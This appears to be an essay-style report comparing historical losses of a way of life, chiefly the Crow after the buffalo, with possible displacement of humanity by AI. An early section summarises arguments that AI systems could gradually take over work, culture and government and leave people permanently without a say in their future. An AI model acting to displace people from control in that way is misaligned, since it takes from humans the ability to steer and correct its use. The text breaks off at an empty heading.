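# When a people's way of life ends: historical cases and what they suggest about displacement by AI

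## The question and how to read the cases

A people can outlive its way of life. Its members go on working, marrying and raising children, but they have lost the practices that told them what was worth doing, and outsiders decide most of what happens to them. Many Indigenous peoples went through this in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and mining and factory towns have gone through milder versions. Some researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a similar loss for all of humanity. People would live on, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems did most of what shapes history. This report asks what would then happen to the meaning of people's lives, and whether the peoples who have already been through such a loss can teach others anything about it. Some writers on AI already compare displacement by AI with colonisation, but the comparison is of little use unless we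 know what happened to the colonised peoples and why.

A way of life consists of the connected practices, roles and standards by which members of a people judge what is worth doing and who has done it well. When a way of life ends, Charles Taylor argues, people can no longer even attempt the things that mattered most to them. His review in The New York Review of Books retells an example from *Radical Hope*, the philosopher Jonathan Lear's book about the Crow people of the western United States. Someone orders a buffalo burger and hears that the last buffalo has been killed. The customer can't have the burger but did at least order it. In a future without restaurants, where the word "ordering" has no use, the customer couldn't even try to order. A ban does less damage than that, since a hunter who defies a ban on hunting is still hunting, and the neighbours may admire the hunter's daring.

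Taylor thinks people in modern societies have trouble picturing this because their lives have many loosely connected parts. If classical music vanished tomorrow, a virtuoso violinist would suffer a hard blow but could still be a spouse, earn money or belong to a church, because success in those things never depended much on the violin. In a society where hunting, war, religion and family honour are all closely connected, people have much less to fall back on. How closely the parts of a people's life were connected therefore matters a good deal in judging how bad a loss was.

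Peoples also have, or lack, the power to decide by their own actions how their history goes on, which we can call collective authorship. Humanity as a whole has it only loosely. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, which comes close to authorship. But it also points out that humanity has no seat of authority and no stated objectives, and that its "goals" emerge from billions of people interacting through markets, culture and the spread of ideas. A people with chiefs and a council could lose something more definite than humanity could, and a sceptic might fairly ask how much authorship humanity has ever had.

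### Displacement by AI

In AI displacement, humans survive but lose their leading role in work, culture and government to AI systems. Gradual disempowerment is the thesis that this could happen step by step, without a takeover, as institutions stop needing people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they could not run without human participation. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to give them a say. If AI does the work and the state is funded by taxes on AI profits, that reason mostly disappears. Organisations that keep people in their old roles lose out to competitors that replace them. People also can't easily use one part of society to protect another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on shaping law and public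 opinion.

This thesis has critics. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in scenarios of this type every feedback loop makes matters worse and nobody seriously resists. Jedlička finds that hard to square with the history of technology, and expects the mere anticipation of very powerful AI to set off conflict that could redirect or reverse the trend. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They think that people might notice what was happening and still fail to coordinate against it. Jedlička's argument seems stronger against the prediction of a smooth decline than against the predicted outcome. A society that fought bitterly over AI might keep its authorship, or might still lose it after the fight.

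People can also lose influence without losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that humans might stay numerous and prosperous while losing their say over where civilisation goes, but it counts this as permanent disempowerment only if no realistic means of restoring that influence remains. It adds that someone has to judge which forms of influence matter, and whose. The distinction between temporary and permanent loss is useful for reading the historical cases, because a people's loss of control over its own future has sometimes been long but not permanent.

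Some people would hand over control to AI on purpose. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that in San Francisco many of those who expect superintelligence regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. Humans would become "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer steered. Teslo dislikes the prospect and does not claim to know whether it will come about. The historical question doesn't depend on whether it does, because peoples have lost their ways of life before, and there are records of what happened to them, though these are often poor.

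### Four things that can end

A people that loses its way of life may lose several separate things. One is a livelihood, the work or food source that keeps its members alive. Another is a role that earns respect, such as warrior, midwife or skilled miner. The people may also lose self-rule and stop passing its culture on to its children.

People can lose their income, standing, self-government or culture while keeping the others. A miner who retires early on a full pension still has an income, but has lost the job that made neighbours listen to them. A conquered farming people may plough the same fields under foreign officials. Exiles without land or a government may still teach their children their old language and law. The children of a rich, self-governing people may grow up speaking another language.

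In practice the losses affect one another. Taylor asks what it could mean to be a father in a society of warriors if a man can't hand on the skills of a warrior. In that example, the end of a role has damaged people's ability to pass on their culture, even though nobody has taken their children away.

How much a loss hurts probably depends on the circumstances around it. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 202,898 people in 22 countries and scored them from 0 to 10 on an index of twelve questions about happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and money worries. In the United States, people with an employer scored 1.50 points higher than the unemployed. In Kenya the gap was 0.09, small enough to be due to chance. This evidence is limited, because "unemployed" may describe quite different lives in the two countries, and the survey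 compared people with and without jobs at one moment rather than following anyone through the loss of one. Still, it is a reason not to assume that losing a job does the same harm everywhere.

Distinguishing the four losses also helps show which cases are most relevant to AI. In the comfortable future that Teslo describes, machines would provide people's livelihood, but people would lose self-rule and many of the roles that now earn respect. The closest precedents would then be peoples who had enough to eat, or came to have enough, after losing their old roles and their independence. Cases in which a people lost its independence and starved at the same time are much harder to learn from.

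### Meaning, happiness and health

In this report, actions have meaning when they make sense and matter to the people who do them. *Validation of the German version of the meaning in life measure* reports a tentative consensus among psychologists that meaning has three parts: purpose (having goals that move one to act), mattering (the sense that one's life is worth living), and coherence (understanding how the events of one's life fit together). The end of a way of life could damage all three. Coherence looks the most vulnerable, since people may no longer be able to explain how the second half of their life follows from the first.

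Happiness and health are distinct from meaning, and VanderWeele and colleagues asked about each separately. Two questions covered how satisfied and how happy people were, two covered physical and mental health, and two covered meaning. The questions on meaning asked how worthwhile people found the things they did and how far they agreed with the statement "I understand my purpose in life". A group can score high on one of these and low on another. Across the 22 countries combined, older people rated their physical health lower than younger people did, but their sense of meaning higher. The survey also ranked countries on 47 measures of well-being. Kenya's ranking for purpose was among its best and its ranking for life satisfaction among its worst, while Sweden's ranking for freedom from money worries was among its best and its ranking for purpose among its worst.

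Larger comparisons show the same pattern. Oishi and Diener's *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life* used Gallup polling from 132 nations and found that life satisfaction was much higher in rich nations but meaning was higher in poor ones, in part because people there were more religious. *Perceived meaning of life and satisfaction with life*, a synthesis of earlier research, also describes a negative correlation between the two across nations. These findings show that one can't infer meaning from income, contentment or health. They don't show that wealth makes life less meaningful, and VanderWeele and colleagues warn that people may understand the same question or ten-point scale differently in different languages and cultures. Still, a people in terrible health may know very well what they are living for, and a people whose health and income recover after a great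 loss may still find that little of what they do makes sense to them.

No one surveyed the Crow in the 1880s about how meaningful they found their lives. For most historical cases, the evidence is what people said, or what others recorded them as saying, and counts of births, illnesses and deaths. Suicides seem the most informative of these counts, and there is some reason to think that suicide rates track how much meaning people find in life. *Residents of Poorer Nations Find Greater Meaning in Life*, an Association for Psychological Science summary of Oishi and Diener's work, notes that the wealthier and less religious nations had higher suicide rates as well as less meaning.

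Suicide rates are only indirect evidence of whether people find their lives meaningful. Most people who find their lives empty do not kill themselves, and people who do kill themselves may be ill, in debt, drunk or in despair over a quarrel. Whether an attempt ends in death depends partly on access to guns or pesticides. Officials may also record a suicide as an accident, especially where families feel ashamed of it. Death rates from all causes are even weaker evidence, because they also rise with epidemics and failed harvests. A high rate is a reason to ask what went wrong with a people's life, but it isn't enough to establish the answer.

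### Confounders, natural experiments and rates

The comparison of nations has another weakness, shared by nearly every historical case. Religion may give people a sense of meaning, but it may also reduce suicide in ways that have little to do with meaning, by forbidding it or by surrounding people with a congregation that notices when they are in trouble. If so, nations with more meaning would have fewer suicides even if meaning itself prevented none, and religion would be a confounder. In the historical cases, confounders are other causes, such as hunger or disease, that came with the loss of a way of life and could explain the same outcome.

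Suppose a people of 2,000 lost their hunt, their food and their land in the same year, and deaths rose from 40 in a normal year to 100 a year. A missionary living among them writes that they are dying of grief. A doctor blames hunger and the infections that spread in the crowded camp where they now live. The death count fits both accounts equally well, and a more careful count would not show which is right, because everything changed at once.

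A comparison would help. Suppose that a neighbouring people, also of 2,000 and with 40 deaths in a normal year, lost its hunt and its land at the same time but still had enough to eat because supply boats could reach it by river. Its deaths rose to 52. The hungry people had 60 extra deaths and the fed people had 12, so hunger now looks like the main cause of the extra deaths among the hungry people, with the other 12 due to the lost hunt, the lost land and everything else.

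Researchers call this a natural experiment, meaning an event that affected some groups but not others that were otherwise similar, so that comparing them shows its effect. Its weakness is that no scientist chose which people the boats would reach, so the two peoples may have differed before the boats came. The boats may also have carried a doctor, or smallpox. And grief may kill mainly people already weakened by hunger, in which case the subtraction understates how many deaths grief contributed to. A natural experiment is good when researchers have looked for such explanations and found that they don't hold up.

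Researchers compare groups of different sizes by converting deaths into rates, usually per 100,000 people per year. For the 2,000 hungry people in the example, 40 deaths is a rate of 2,000 per 100,000, and 100 deaths is a rate of 5,000. Rates are unreliable for small groups. In a village of 500 people, a single suicide gives a rate of 200 per 100,000 that year, and the rate may be zero the next. Averaged over ten years, that one death gives a rate of 20 per 100,000, and a second death would double it. Researchers who study small communities therefore combine data from many years or many villages, because a high rate in one village in one year means very little.

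### Five questions for every case

Comparing groups as different as buffalo hunters and steelworkers requires asking the same four questions about each. The first is what ended, which could be the livelihood, the respected roles, self-rule, the teaching of children, or several of these. The second is what lasted, because a surviving language, ceremony or piece of land may explain a later recovery better than anything a government did. The third is what other harms came with the loss. Hunger, epidemics, alcohol and violence are the usual ones, and they are the most likely confounders. The fourth is what followed and for how long, both for those who remembered the old life and for the children.

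The last question is who tells the story. Missionaries, officials and anthropologists wrote much of the record, and they often had reasons to see the people they described as dying or grateful. The people themselves often spoke long after the events, as the Crow chief Plenty Coups did in the late 1920s when he said of the time after the buffalo that "nothing happened". People recalling events so much later may get dates and numbers wrong, but their accounts are better evidence than any death count of whether their lives still made sense.

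## The Crow after the buffalo

Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about what Plenty Coups could have meant by "nothing happened". Lear, a philosopher and psychoanalyst at the University of Chicago, thought the old chief might have been stating a fact. On this reading, once the Crow could no longer hunt buffalo or make war, nothing they did counted as an event by their own standards. If that is right, losing a way of life is worse than losing a livelihood and different from being unhappy. But the Crow did a good deal after the buffalo were gone, much of it under Plenty Coups's leadership, and it is not obvious how Lear's argument fits with that.

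### From the hunting grounds to the reservation

The Crow, who call themselves the Apsáalooke, hunted buffalo in and around the Yellowstone valley in what is now Montana. They travelled in bands, each with its own chief, and fought their neighbours for the land the herds grazed on. Their main enemies were the Sioux, Cheyenne and Arapaho, who together greatly outnumbered them. Plenty Coups, born in 1848, lived like this until he was about 35.

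When the Sioux and Cheyenne went to war with the United States over the gold of the Black Hills, the Crow took the American side. Plenty Coups later explained why in a passage that the Montana Office of Public Instruction's *Hearing Native Voices* reprints for schools. He said the chiefs knew there were too many white people to beat. The Crow had always fought these tribes and "might as well do so now", and helping the whites would win their friendship. He said the Crow chose the alliance because it was the only course "which might save our beautiful country for us", not because they loved the whites.

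The Crow kept some of their land. Between 1851 and 1904 they lost 35 million acres, according to the Montana Historical Society's *Pretty Shield's Success*, and smallpox killed hundreds of them in 1872. In 1880 Plenty Coups and five other leaders travelled to Washington because the government wanted another 1.6 million acres. Its own agent had warned that the Crow would not part with the land unless forced, frightened or badgered into it. By the early 1880s hunters had killed nearly all the buffalo. In 1884 about 900 Crow moved from Stillwater, Montana, to the area around the Little Bighorn River and Pryor Creek, where the reservation lies today. A government agent proposed the move, but Crow leaders under Plenty Coups dictated the details, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of Frederick Hoxie's history of the tribe.

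On the reservation the Crow could no longer live as they had. The United States forbade war between tribes, outlawed Native ceremonies and required Native children to attend government or mission schools. Many Crow became Christians and took up farming.

Plenty Coups told his life story to Frank Linderman through an interpreter in the late 1920s. Linderman had come to Montana at 16 and worked as a trapper, cowhand, newspaper editor and politician before he began recording the stories of the Plains peoples (Montana Historical Society, *Frank Bird Linderman*). Plenty Coups talked readily about his youth but said almost nothing about the decades after the buffalo were gone, except that his people's hearts "fell to the ground", that they could not lift them up again, and that after this nothing happened.

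### Why nothing could happen

Lear first heard those words in a lunchtime lecture at Yale in the late 1980s, and they upset him. More than a decade later, they came back to him on a walk beside Lake Michigan. In the University of Notre Dame interview *Radical Hope Retrospective*, he describes a philosophical exercise he set himself, which was to ask what Plenty Coups might have meant if he was trying to say something true. Lear adds, "I don't know what he really meant".

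His answer starts from the practice of counting coups. A coup was a particular kind of brave deed against an enemy. A Crow warrior might plant a stick in the ground in front of the enemy, which committed him to defend that spot or die there. Or he might strike an enemy before killing him and later recount the deed to the community, as Tucker's review of *Radical Hope* (2009) describes. The highest honours went to men with many coups, which explains the chief's name.

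Lear then asks why a people would honour this above everything else. As Taylor sets out his explanation in The New York Review of Books, the Crow were nomads whose territory moved with them. A farming people can put up a fence, but the Crow had to claim the animals around them wherever they were, and make rivals accept the claim. A warrior who planted his stick and held his ground made the enemy recognise a Crow boundary. Killing the enemy was not enough, since he had to acknowledge the boundary first.

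War was also part of most other things the Crow did. Robert Lowie, an anthropologist who visited them in the early twentieth century, wrote that girls as well as boys got their names from a famous man's exploits, that women gained honour from their husbands' deeds, and that the Sun Dance, a major ceremony, was a prayer for revenge. The fighting had ended decades before his visits, so he must have relied on the memories of older people, who may have remembered a tidier society than the one they grew up in. Still, if he was even roughly right, a Crow child learned what a good life was largely by learning about war.

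Lear argues that an act can become impossible when the way of life around it ends, just as no one can order a buffalo burger once restaurants have vanished. A Crow warrior of 1870 could plant his stick, lose the fight and die, and everyone would know what he had tried to do. A man who planted the same stick on the reservation in 1890 faced no enemy who might cross the line, and was not defending a hunting ground. He could no longer count a coup or even fail in the attempt. He could make the same movements, but Lear says they would have been "a somewhat pathetic expression of nostalgia".

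Lear extends this to the rest of Crow life. If the events worth telling were brave deeds, hunts, and the preparations and celebrations around them, then the end of hunting and war left a Crow with nothing from which to make a life story. *What does it mean to hope?*, in The Christian Century, quotes Lear as saying there is "no importantly first-person narrative" to tell of the later period. People still ate, married and died, but they no longer had the concepts that would have made those things episodes in a Crow life. Lear calls this loss cultural devastation.

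Pretty Shield, a Crow medicine woman born in 1856, also told her story to Linderman, and said of her old age on the reservation, "I am trying to live a life that I do not understand." Her remark is in some ways better evidence for Lear than Plenty Coups's "nothing happened," because she said outright that she had trouble understanding, while his words need a good deal of interpretation before they support a theory about concepts.

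Lear rejects the simpler explanation that the world looked empty to Plenty Coups because he was depressed or grieving. His first objection, as Chokr's review of *Radical Hope* (2007) explains, is that Plenty Coups made a claim about the world, and the psychological reading turns it into a claim about his state of mind. His second objection concerns the principle, often recommended by philosophers, that we should interpret other people so that what they say comes out true or reasonable. Lear accepts the principle but points out that readers tend to apply it with their own sense of what is reasonable. We are familiar with depression but not with the end of all events, so we interpret Plenty Coups's words as a sign of depression. Lear also rejects the reading on which "nothing happened" is only a figure of speech for the end of the old customs.

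These are good reasons to look for another reading, but they don't show that the psychological one is false. Plenty Coups had just spoken of fallen hearts, and in the next sentence he said there was little singing anywhere. Both remarks are about how people felt. The two readings are also compatible, since people who can no longer do anything they respect may well become depressed.

### The Chickadee

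The second half of Lear's book is about how Plenty Coups avoided despair, and it centers on a dream.

As a boy of nine, or eleven in some accounts, Plenty Coups went into the mountains to fast and seek a vision, as young Crow men did. The web essay *Plenty Coups* recounts that he saw buffalo pour out of a hole in the earth and vanish, and strange spotted animals take their place. He then saw a great wind blow down every tree in a forest except the one where the Chickadee lived. This small bird already had a place in Crow tradition. In the dream, it was the weakest of its kind in body and the strongest in mind, a good listener who learned from the successes and failures of others.

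The Crow interpreted dreams together, and they took this one as a warning that the life they knew would end and as advice to listen and learn as the Chickadee did. They understood that if they followed this advice, they would survive and keep their land. The dream did not show what life would be like afterwards.

That gap makes the hope radical, in Lear's sense. Plenty Coups hoped that the Crow would live well again, at a time when living well meant hunting and fighting and he had reason to think that both would end. Someone who hopes for rain knows what rain is, but he had to hope for something good that he could not yet describe. This differs from optimism, because he expected the disaster, and from mere endurance, because he thought that something worth having would come after it. Taylor finds the idea persuasive but wonders whether anyone can sustain such a hope without faith in something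 definite, such as God, history or human resilience. Plenty Coups had such a faith, since the Crow believed that they were under God's protection, so his example doesn't show whether people without one could do the same.

There is also only weak evidence that the dream guided the Crow before the collapse, which Lear's argument requires even if the dream was not a real prophecy. Plenty Coups told Linderman about the dream some seventy years after he had it, when everybody knew that cattle had replaced the buffalo. He may have remembered it exactly, but he may also have honestly remembered it as clearer than it was, or added to it over decades of retelling.

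Hope of this kind required a new idea of courage. The Crow had what philosophers call a thick concept of courage, one tied to detailed practices. A brave man planted his stick and did not retreat. After 1884 that concept gave no guidance, because no one could act on it any more. Lear draws a thinner concept from Aristotle, who also saw the battlefield as the main place for courage but defined it more generally, as a mean between cowardice and rashness. Lear's version does not depend on warfare. It is the ability to face a frightening situation clearly and act well in it, even without fully understanding what one is aiming for. A coward fails at this because he is afraid to look, and a rash person because he prefers an outburst that feels good.

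Lear thinks that Plenty Coups managed the change from the thick concept to the thin one by drawing on Crow traditions. For example, at the burial of the Unknown Soldier near Washington in 1921, Plenty Coups laid down his coup stick. In Lear's interpretation, as Tucker reports it, this apparent surrender was a final planting of the stick, and by giving up the symbol of protecting Crow land, Plenty Coups helped to protect the land itself. The new policy also involved schooling. "With what the white man knows he can oppress us," Plenty Coups told young Crow, but if they learned it too, the white man could never do so again.

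### Sitting Bull's refusal

Sitting Bull, the Hunkpapa Sioux leader, thought cooperating with the United States was dishonourable. In 1867, in remarks reprinted by the Montana Office of Public Instruction, he said he would rather have bullet holes in his skin than deal with people who made a brave carry water and haul manure. A decade later, after the Sioux and their allies had destroyed George Custer's force at the Little Bighorn, he refused to settle on a reservation. "Now we are poor but we are free," he said. He gave in only in 1881, because his followers were tired of cold and hunger. He still had contempt for the life that awaited them, and said that Indians who lived on government rations were "neither red warriors nor white farmers" and "neither wolf nor dog".

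That last remark is close to Lear's thesis. Sitting Bull was describing people who met neither the old standards nor the new ones, but he drew the opposite conclusion, that if life on the reservation could not be good, it was better to hold out, even at the risk of death.

Lear says that both men deserve respect and, by Taylor's account, avoids choosing between them. Taylor himself thinks the book shows that Plenty Coups was more in touch with reality, because his cooperation was wary and it worked. The Crow kept a large territory, and in the early twentieth century Plenty Coups led several delegations to Washington to defend it. Public Discourse puts the present reservation at 2.2 million acres and gives Plenty Coups most of the credit.

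Chokr is not convinced that Plenty Coups was vindicated. He asks whether anyone can say so without looking at what has happened to the Crow since, and whether the Crow survived only by ceasing to be recognisably Crow. These seem the right questions, though Chokr leaves them open.

A more basic problem with judging the two policies by their results is that the Crow and the Sioux were in different positions. The Crow were a small people and already had the Sioux as enemies, so an alliance with the United States brought them protection at once. The same alliance would have given the Sioux nothing comparable, because American miners were entering land that the Sioux claimed. The government also had reasons to reward the Crow as a useful ally, which it did not have for the Sioux, who had just beaten its cavalry. So we can't treat the two peoples as a natural experiment comparing hope with defiance,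 and even if Plenty Coups chose well for the Crow, that doesn't show that Sitting Bull chose badly for the Sioux.

Lear's thin concept of courage doesn't settle the matter either. If courage means facing a terrible situation clearly and acting well in it, Sitting Bull has a good claim to it. He seems to have seen exactly what reservation life would be like.

### Impossible or unintelligible?

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, argues in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope* (2009) that Lear conflates two kinds of loss, an objection he developed with Sean Kelly. A way of life may become impossible, or it may become unintelligible, so that people can no longer see why anyone would want to live like that.

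Dreyfus uses love to explain the difference between impossibility and unintelligibility. Someone whose partner dies has lost a way of life that still makes sense to them, and they long to have it back. Someone who falls out of love can't understand what the attraction was, and would be embarrassed if the old partner returned. By this test, both of Lear's restaurant stories describe impossibility, because a person can still pine for buffalo burgers after the buffalo run out or restaurants disappear. Loving buffalo burgers would become unintelligible to a devotee who turned into a crusading vegetarian and found it disgusting that anyone ever ordered one.

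Dreyfus thinks that only the second kind of loss amounts to the total collapse of a culture. He would presumably ask whether Plenty Coups, when he laid down the coup stick, still admired the fighting life and knew that it was over, or had come to find it baffling that men would fight over territory and scalp one another. The record suggests that he still admired it. He told Linderman that he could talk for much longer about war and horse-stealing, as people do about something they miss.

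Lear replied in the same journal with *Response to Hubert Dreyfus and Nancy Sherman* (2009), which centers on what he calls practical intelligibility. He argues that we easily overlook its breakdown because we tend to treat questions about what makes sense as questions for theoretical reason. In his foreword to the German edition, *Radikale Hoffnung* (2023), he writes that the Crow could still understand in theory how people had once lived courageously. They could feel nostalgia for those times and even wish them back, but they could not use that understanding to work out what to aim at now or how to get there.

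The distinction is real, because a historian can know exactly what honour required of a medieval knight without that knowledge helping them decide how to live. Dreyfus's lover who longs for a dead partner may be in the same position, remembering the old life clearly but not knowing how to live the next day. So Lear can accept that the old Crow life remained intelligible in Dreyfus's sense and still say that the Crow had lost something that hunger or defeat alone would not have taken from them.

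The same distinction helps with a worry that Chokr raises in passing. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that it makes little sense to speak of people who think in wholly different concepts, because if we can describe their concepts, we must already share a good deal with them. Lear's readers do seem to understand counting coups well enough after a few pages, but they only have to understand it in theory, not live by it.

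Lear's reply, however, opens his claim to challenge. The claim is now about guidance rather than events, so we can look in the historical record for evidence of whether the Crow knew what to aim at.

In March 1890, six years after the move, Plenty Coups gave his followers a speech, which the *Billings Gazette* reported. He wanted wagons, plows and mowing machines, and approved of buying them with the rent from grazing leases. He said cattlemen could stay only if they paid, and that they should hire Crow for half their hands and pay them the same as whites. No white man was to cut hay on Crow land, because the Crow meant to cut it themselves and sell it to the whites. He did not want sheep. "This is our land and not the white men's," he said, and he invited anyone who disagreed to stand up and speak.

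This man knew what to do next. He also knew what it was to be a chief, which, on Lear's account, the collapse had put in doubt. He still acted on at least one old purpose, holding the land, though he now pursued it with leases and mowing machines.

Lear could answer that leases and hay are only means. Someone can know how to get a fair price for hay without knowing what would make life on a reservation a good Crow life. He could add that Plenty Coups was the exception, the one person the dream had prepared. Both answers are reasonable, but they narrow the claim to the idea that many Crow, for some time, had lost their idea of a good life but kept many of their smaller aims. That is still a terrible loss, but it is a much weaker claim than that nothing happened.

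### Whose life stopped making sense?

In *The fate of a warrior culture*, Sherman (2009) presents Lear's question as how a nation goes on when the concepts it has lived by for centuries are gone, and what it would mean for it not to go on. Sherman also observes that Lear writes from a first-person point of view, both singular and collective, with himself in the role of analyst. Lear is asking what "we", the Crow, should now count as living well, rather than what people owe one another.

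But "we" covers many people, and not all of them lost what a chief lost. Taylor's argument that modern people have more roles to fall back on depends on what roles a person has. A Crow man who had been a warrior had few others, while Pretty Shield had more. Her elders had taught her to harvest plants, preserve meat, cook and sew, and she went on doing much of this on the reservation. She became a healer and a midwife. When her daughter died of an untreated infection in 1924, she took in her grandchildren, including a baby called Alma. On Taylor's view she should have been among the luckier ones, but she said that she did not understand her life.

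Her later words suggest why. According to the Montana Historical Society, she kept Alma out of the government school as long as she could, telling her to pretend to be ill whenever officials came by. Alma eventually had to go, and later attended a boarding school in South Dakota, where she spoke only English and could not follow Crow customs. Pretty Shield said it hurt to push her children "into this new way". She added, "It's just as if I am nothing," and "I am at the brink of no more."

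Pretty Shield was talking here about losing the power to pass on her role and skills, not about buffalo or war. She still had the role and the skills herself. A deliberate school policy caused this loss decades after the herds disappeared, and it could have done the same to a people whose hunting was never interrupted. The worst of it seems to have come for her in the 1930s, whereas Plenty Coups's sentence alone would suggest that the Crow way of life ended in the early 1880s.

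After some years of ranch work and raising children, Alma, by then Alma Snell, had a dream about her grandmother, Pretty Shield, and she spent the rest of her life teaching people about Crow plants, healing and customs. The Crow historian Mardell Plainfeather, quoted in Simply Local Billings, says Pretty Shield "merely did her job" as a mother and grandmother, which was to teach the children how to survive.

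### What happened after nothing happened

Historians have found events in the decades that Plenty Coups passed over. Hoxie (1997), in *Parading through History*, argues that the Crow built a modern nation in the middle of conquest and dislocation. In 1920 their leaders secured the Crow Act, which moved reservation land into the private ownership of tribal members, in the hope of keeping white settlers off it. In 1935, three years after Plenty Coups died, the tribe voted down the government's plan to reorganise how tribes ruled themselves. Both actions seem inconsistent with the idea that nothing could happen to the Crow. Plenty Coups might not have cared what historians concluded, since he said in 1925 that their opinions of his people did not interest him.

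Lear's defenders could reply, probably correctly, that politics of this kind did not count as events by the old standards. But if they dismiss every later achievement because the old standards didn't cover it, no evidence could count against the argument. Cases in which the Crow themselves applied the old standards to something new are a better test.

The Crow used to hold ceremonies for warriors coming home, but these lapsed when the wars between tribes stopped. Tucker reports that they revived them when Crow men and women served in American wars, from the First World War to Iraq and Afghanistan. Joe Medicine Crow, a Crow soldier in the US Army in the Second World War, by his own account did in Europe the four things that traditionally made a man a war chief: he touched a living enemy, took an enemy's weapon, led a successful war party and made off with the enemy's horses, which belonged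 to German SS officers. The Crow honoured him as a war chief, and he became the tribe's historian.

About sixty years after the move to the reservation, a deed in the Second World War counted as counting coups, although Lear had written that nothing could once the world of war between tribes broke down. The deed kept its form and its honour but lost its original purpose, which was to force a rival to recognise a Crow boundary. Crow boundaries were not in dispute in the war with Germany. A society also can't organise its daily life around an opportunity that comes once in a generation, in somebody else's war. Even so, the concept stretched a good deal further than the restaurant example suggests.

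Lear came to see this. He had written in the book that the Crow would need a new kind of poet, who would use the past to create new ways of living and not just feel nostalgic about it. Years later he helped bring Crow artists and curators to the Field Museum in Chicago, where Nina Sanders became the first Crow curator of an exhibition. She had to argue for a year over how to design it and who got to decide. At the celebration afterwards, a tribal leader told her, "You have counted coups today." Lear tells this story in the interview with the University of Notre Dame and agrees with the leader, saying that it took a hundred years but he watched the concept of counting coups come back to life. He helped arrange the exhibition, so he is not a neutral witness, but the description of her work as counting coups came from a Crow leader.

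Language and ceremony also lasted, though it is hard to measure how much. Public Discourse reports that 85 per cent of the tribe's 11,000 members speak Crow as their first language, but the figure is undated and probably old, and it may not hold for children now. Lear stayed in a cabin near the reservation, next to a field where people held the Sun Dance. The Crow had given up their own version of that ceremony in the 1870s, and in 1941 they adopted the Shoshone version, which did not include the prayer for revenge that Lowie thought was the purpose of the Crow one.

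### One old man's sentence

Plenty Coups's remark reads differently in context. He first told Linderman that he had not described half of what happened when he was young. He then said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell, and "After this nothing happened." He added, "Besides, you know that part of my life as well as I do," and said that Linderman had seen what happened to the Crow when the buffalo went away.

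On this reading, the famous words may be partly an old man's way of ending an interview. He had enjoyed talking about his youth, but the later years were painful and his listener had lived through many of them, so there was nothing to tell. He also contradicts himself within a few words, saying that nothing happened and then referring to what happened. This does not refute Lear, because a person can decline to talk about a period when nothing in it seemed worth telling, which is roughly Lear's point. But it makes the plain reading more plausible than it seems when the four words are read alone.

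Elsewhere in Linderman's book, Plenty Coups sounds less despairing. Looking back on the alliance with the United States, he said, "my heart sings because we acted as we did". The decision to form the alliance came before the buffalo went, but he was judging it by its results, so his heart had lifted a little by the late 1920s. Lear's theory has to account for this remark as well as the despairing one.

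We also have the words only in English. The Montana Office of Public Instruction warns teachers that non-Indian translators of speeches like these edited and summarised them, sometimes without meaning to. This matters especially here because so much depends on the word "happened". If the Crow verb was closer to "we did nothing" or "nothing good came", the philosophical puzzle changes or disappears. Pretty Shield's sentence is uncertain for the same reason. *Pretty-shield* (1973), the Bison Books reprint of Linderman's book about her, explains that she spoke through an interpreter and in sign language.

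Lear acknowledges much of this. Tucker notes how often he disclaims historical accuracy, and in the German foreword Lear calls the book a thought experiment. He wanted to know what it would be for events to come to an end, and whether any people could face this. It hardly matters for that purpose if Plenty Coups meant something else, but it matters a great deal for anyone who wants to use the Crow as a precedent, because a thought experiment about them is not evidence of what happened to them. Tucker wonders whether Lear could have made more use of the methods researchers use to study how people actually live. This is a fair complaint, since the book draws general lessons from a real people.

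Only some of what Crow people think of the story is on record. When Lear spoke at Little Big Horn College, on the reservation, soon after the book came out, an elder interrupted him within a minute to ask who his people were. Lear said he was Jewish. The audience then wanted to know how the Jews had survived, because they were not sure the Crow would still be there in fifty years, and the discussion never reached *Radical Hope*. They neither disputed nor endorsed his theory. The second edition of Linderman's book, Charter Books' *Plenty-coups*, may be a more pointed comment. Two members of the Crow Nation wrote its introduction, and its afterword describes the chief's important role in the early reservation years, the years when, by his account, nothing happened.

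Even with a perfect translation, we couldn't tell from two old people's memories how much of the damage came from lost meaning and how much from hunger. The Crow lost the buffalo in the same years that they lost land, went hungry and buried the victims of epidemics. Pretty Shield's father had died in the smallpox of 1872. Any of these could make hearts fall to the ground. Unlike lost meaning, hunger left traces in people's bodies that researchers could later measure.

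## Heights, deaths and incomes after the bison slaughter

In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes on the Great Plains* (2023), the economists Feir, Gillezeau and Jones used body heights, census returns and incomes to compare Native nations that had relied on the bison with nations that never did. They found that in the bison nations, children born after the slaughter lacked the height advantage their elders had enjoyed, more children died, and incomes are still lower today.

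### How the herds disappeared

Between 10 and 30 million bison lived in North America before European settlement. By 1870, hunting, drought and competition from settlers' cattle had reduced them to about 8 million, and twenty years later fewer than 500 were left.

The railway brought hunters into the middle of the herds in the 1860s. In 1871 tanners in England and Germany found a profitable way to turn bison hides into leather, and hide hunters poured onto the Plains. In 1875 traders shipped about a million hides to England and France. The southern herd was gone by 1879, and the northern herd by 1883.

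In treaties of the late 1860s, the United States promised the Comanche, Lakota and other nations payments, public goods and the exclusive right to hunt the bison herds in return for large areas of land. The government did not enforce the hunting right. Many army commanders believed that Native people would not settle on reservations while there were bison to hunt, and generals encouraged their troops to shoot the animals for food, sport or practice.

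The speed of the slaughter surprised almost everyone. An earlier version of the study, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2019), quotes S. C. Gwynne's history of the Comanche, which describes a group of men who left their reservation in spring 1878 for a traditional hunt. They knew hide hunters had killed many bison but never doubted that some herds remained. They found only carcasses and bones. By the early 1880s people on the Plains were eating horses, mules and old clothing, because there was little other game and government food was inadequate or never came. Some gathered bison bones and sold them for fertiliser.

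### How the comparison works

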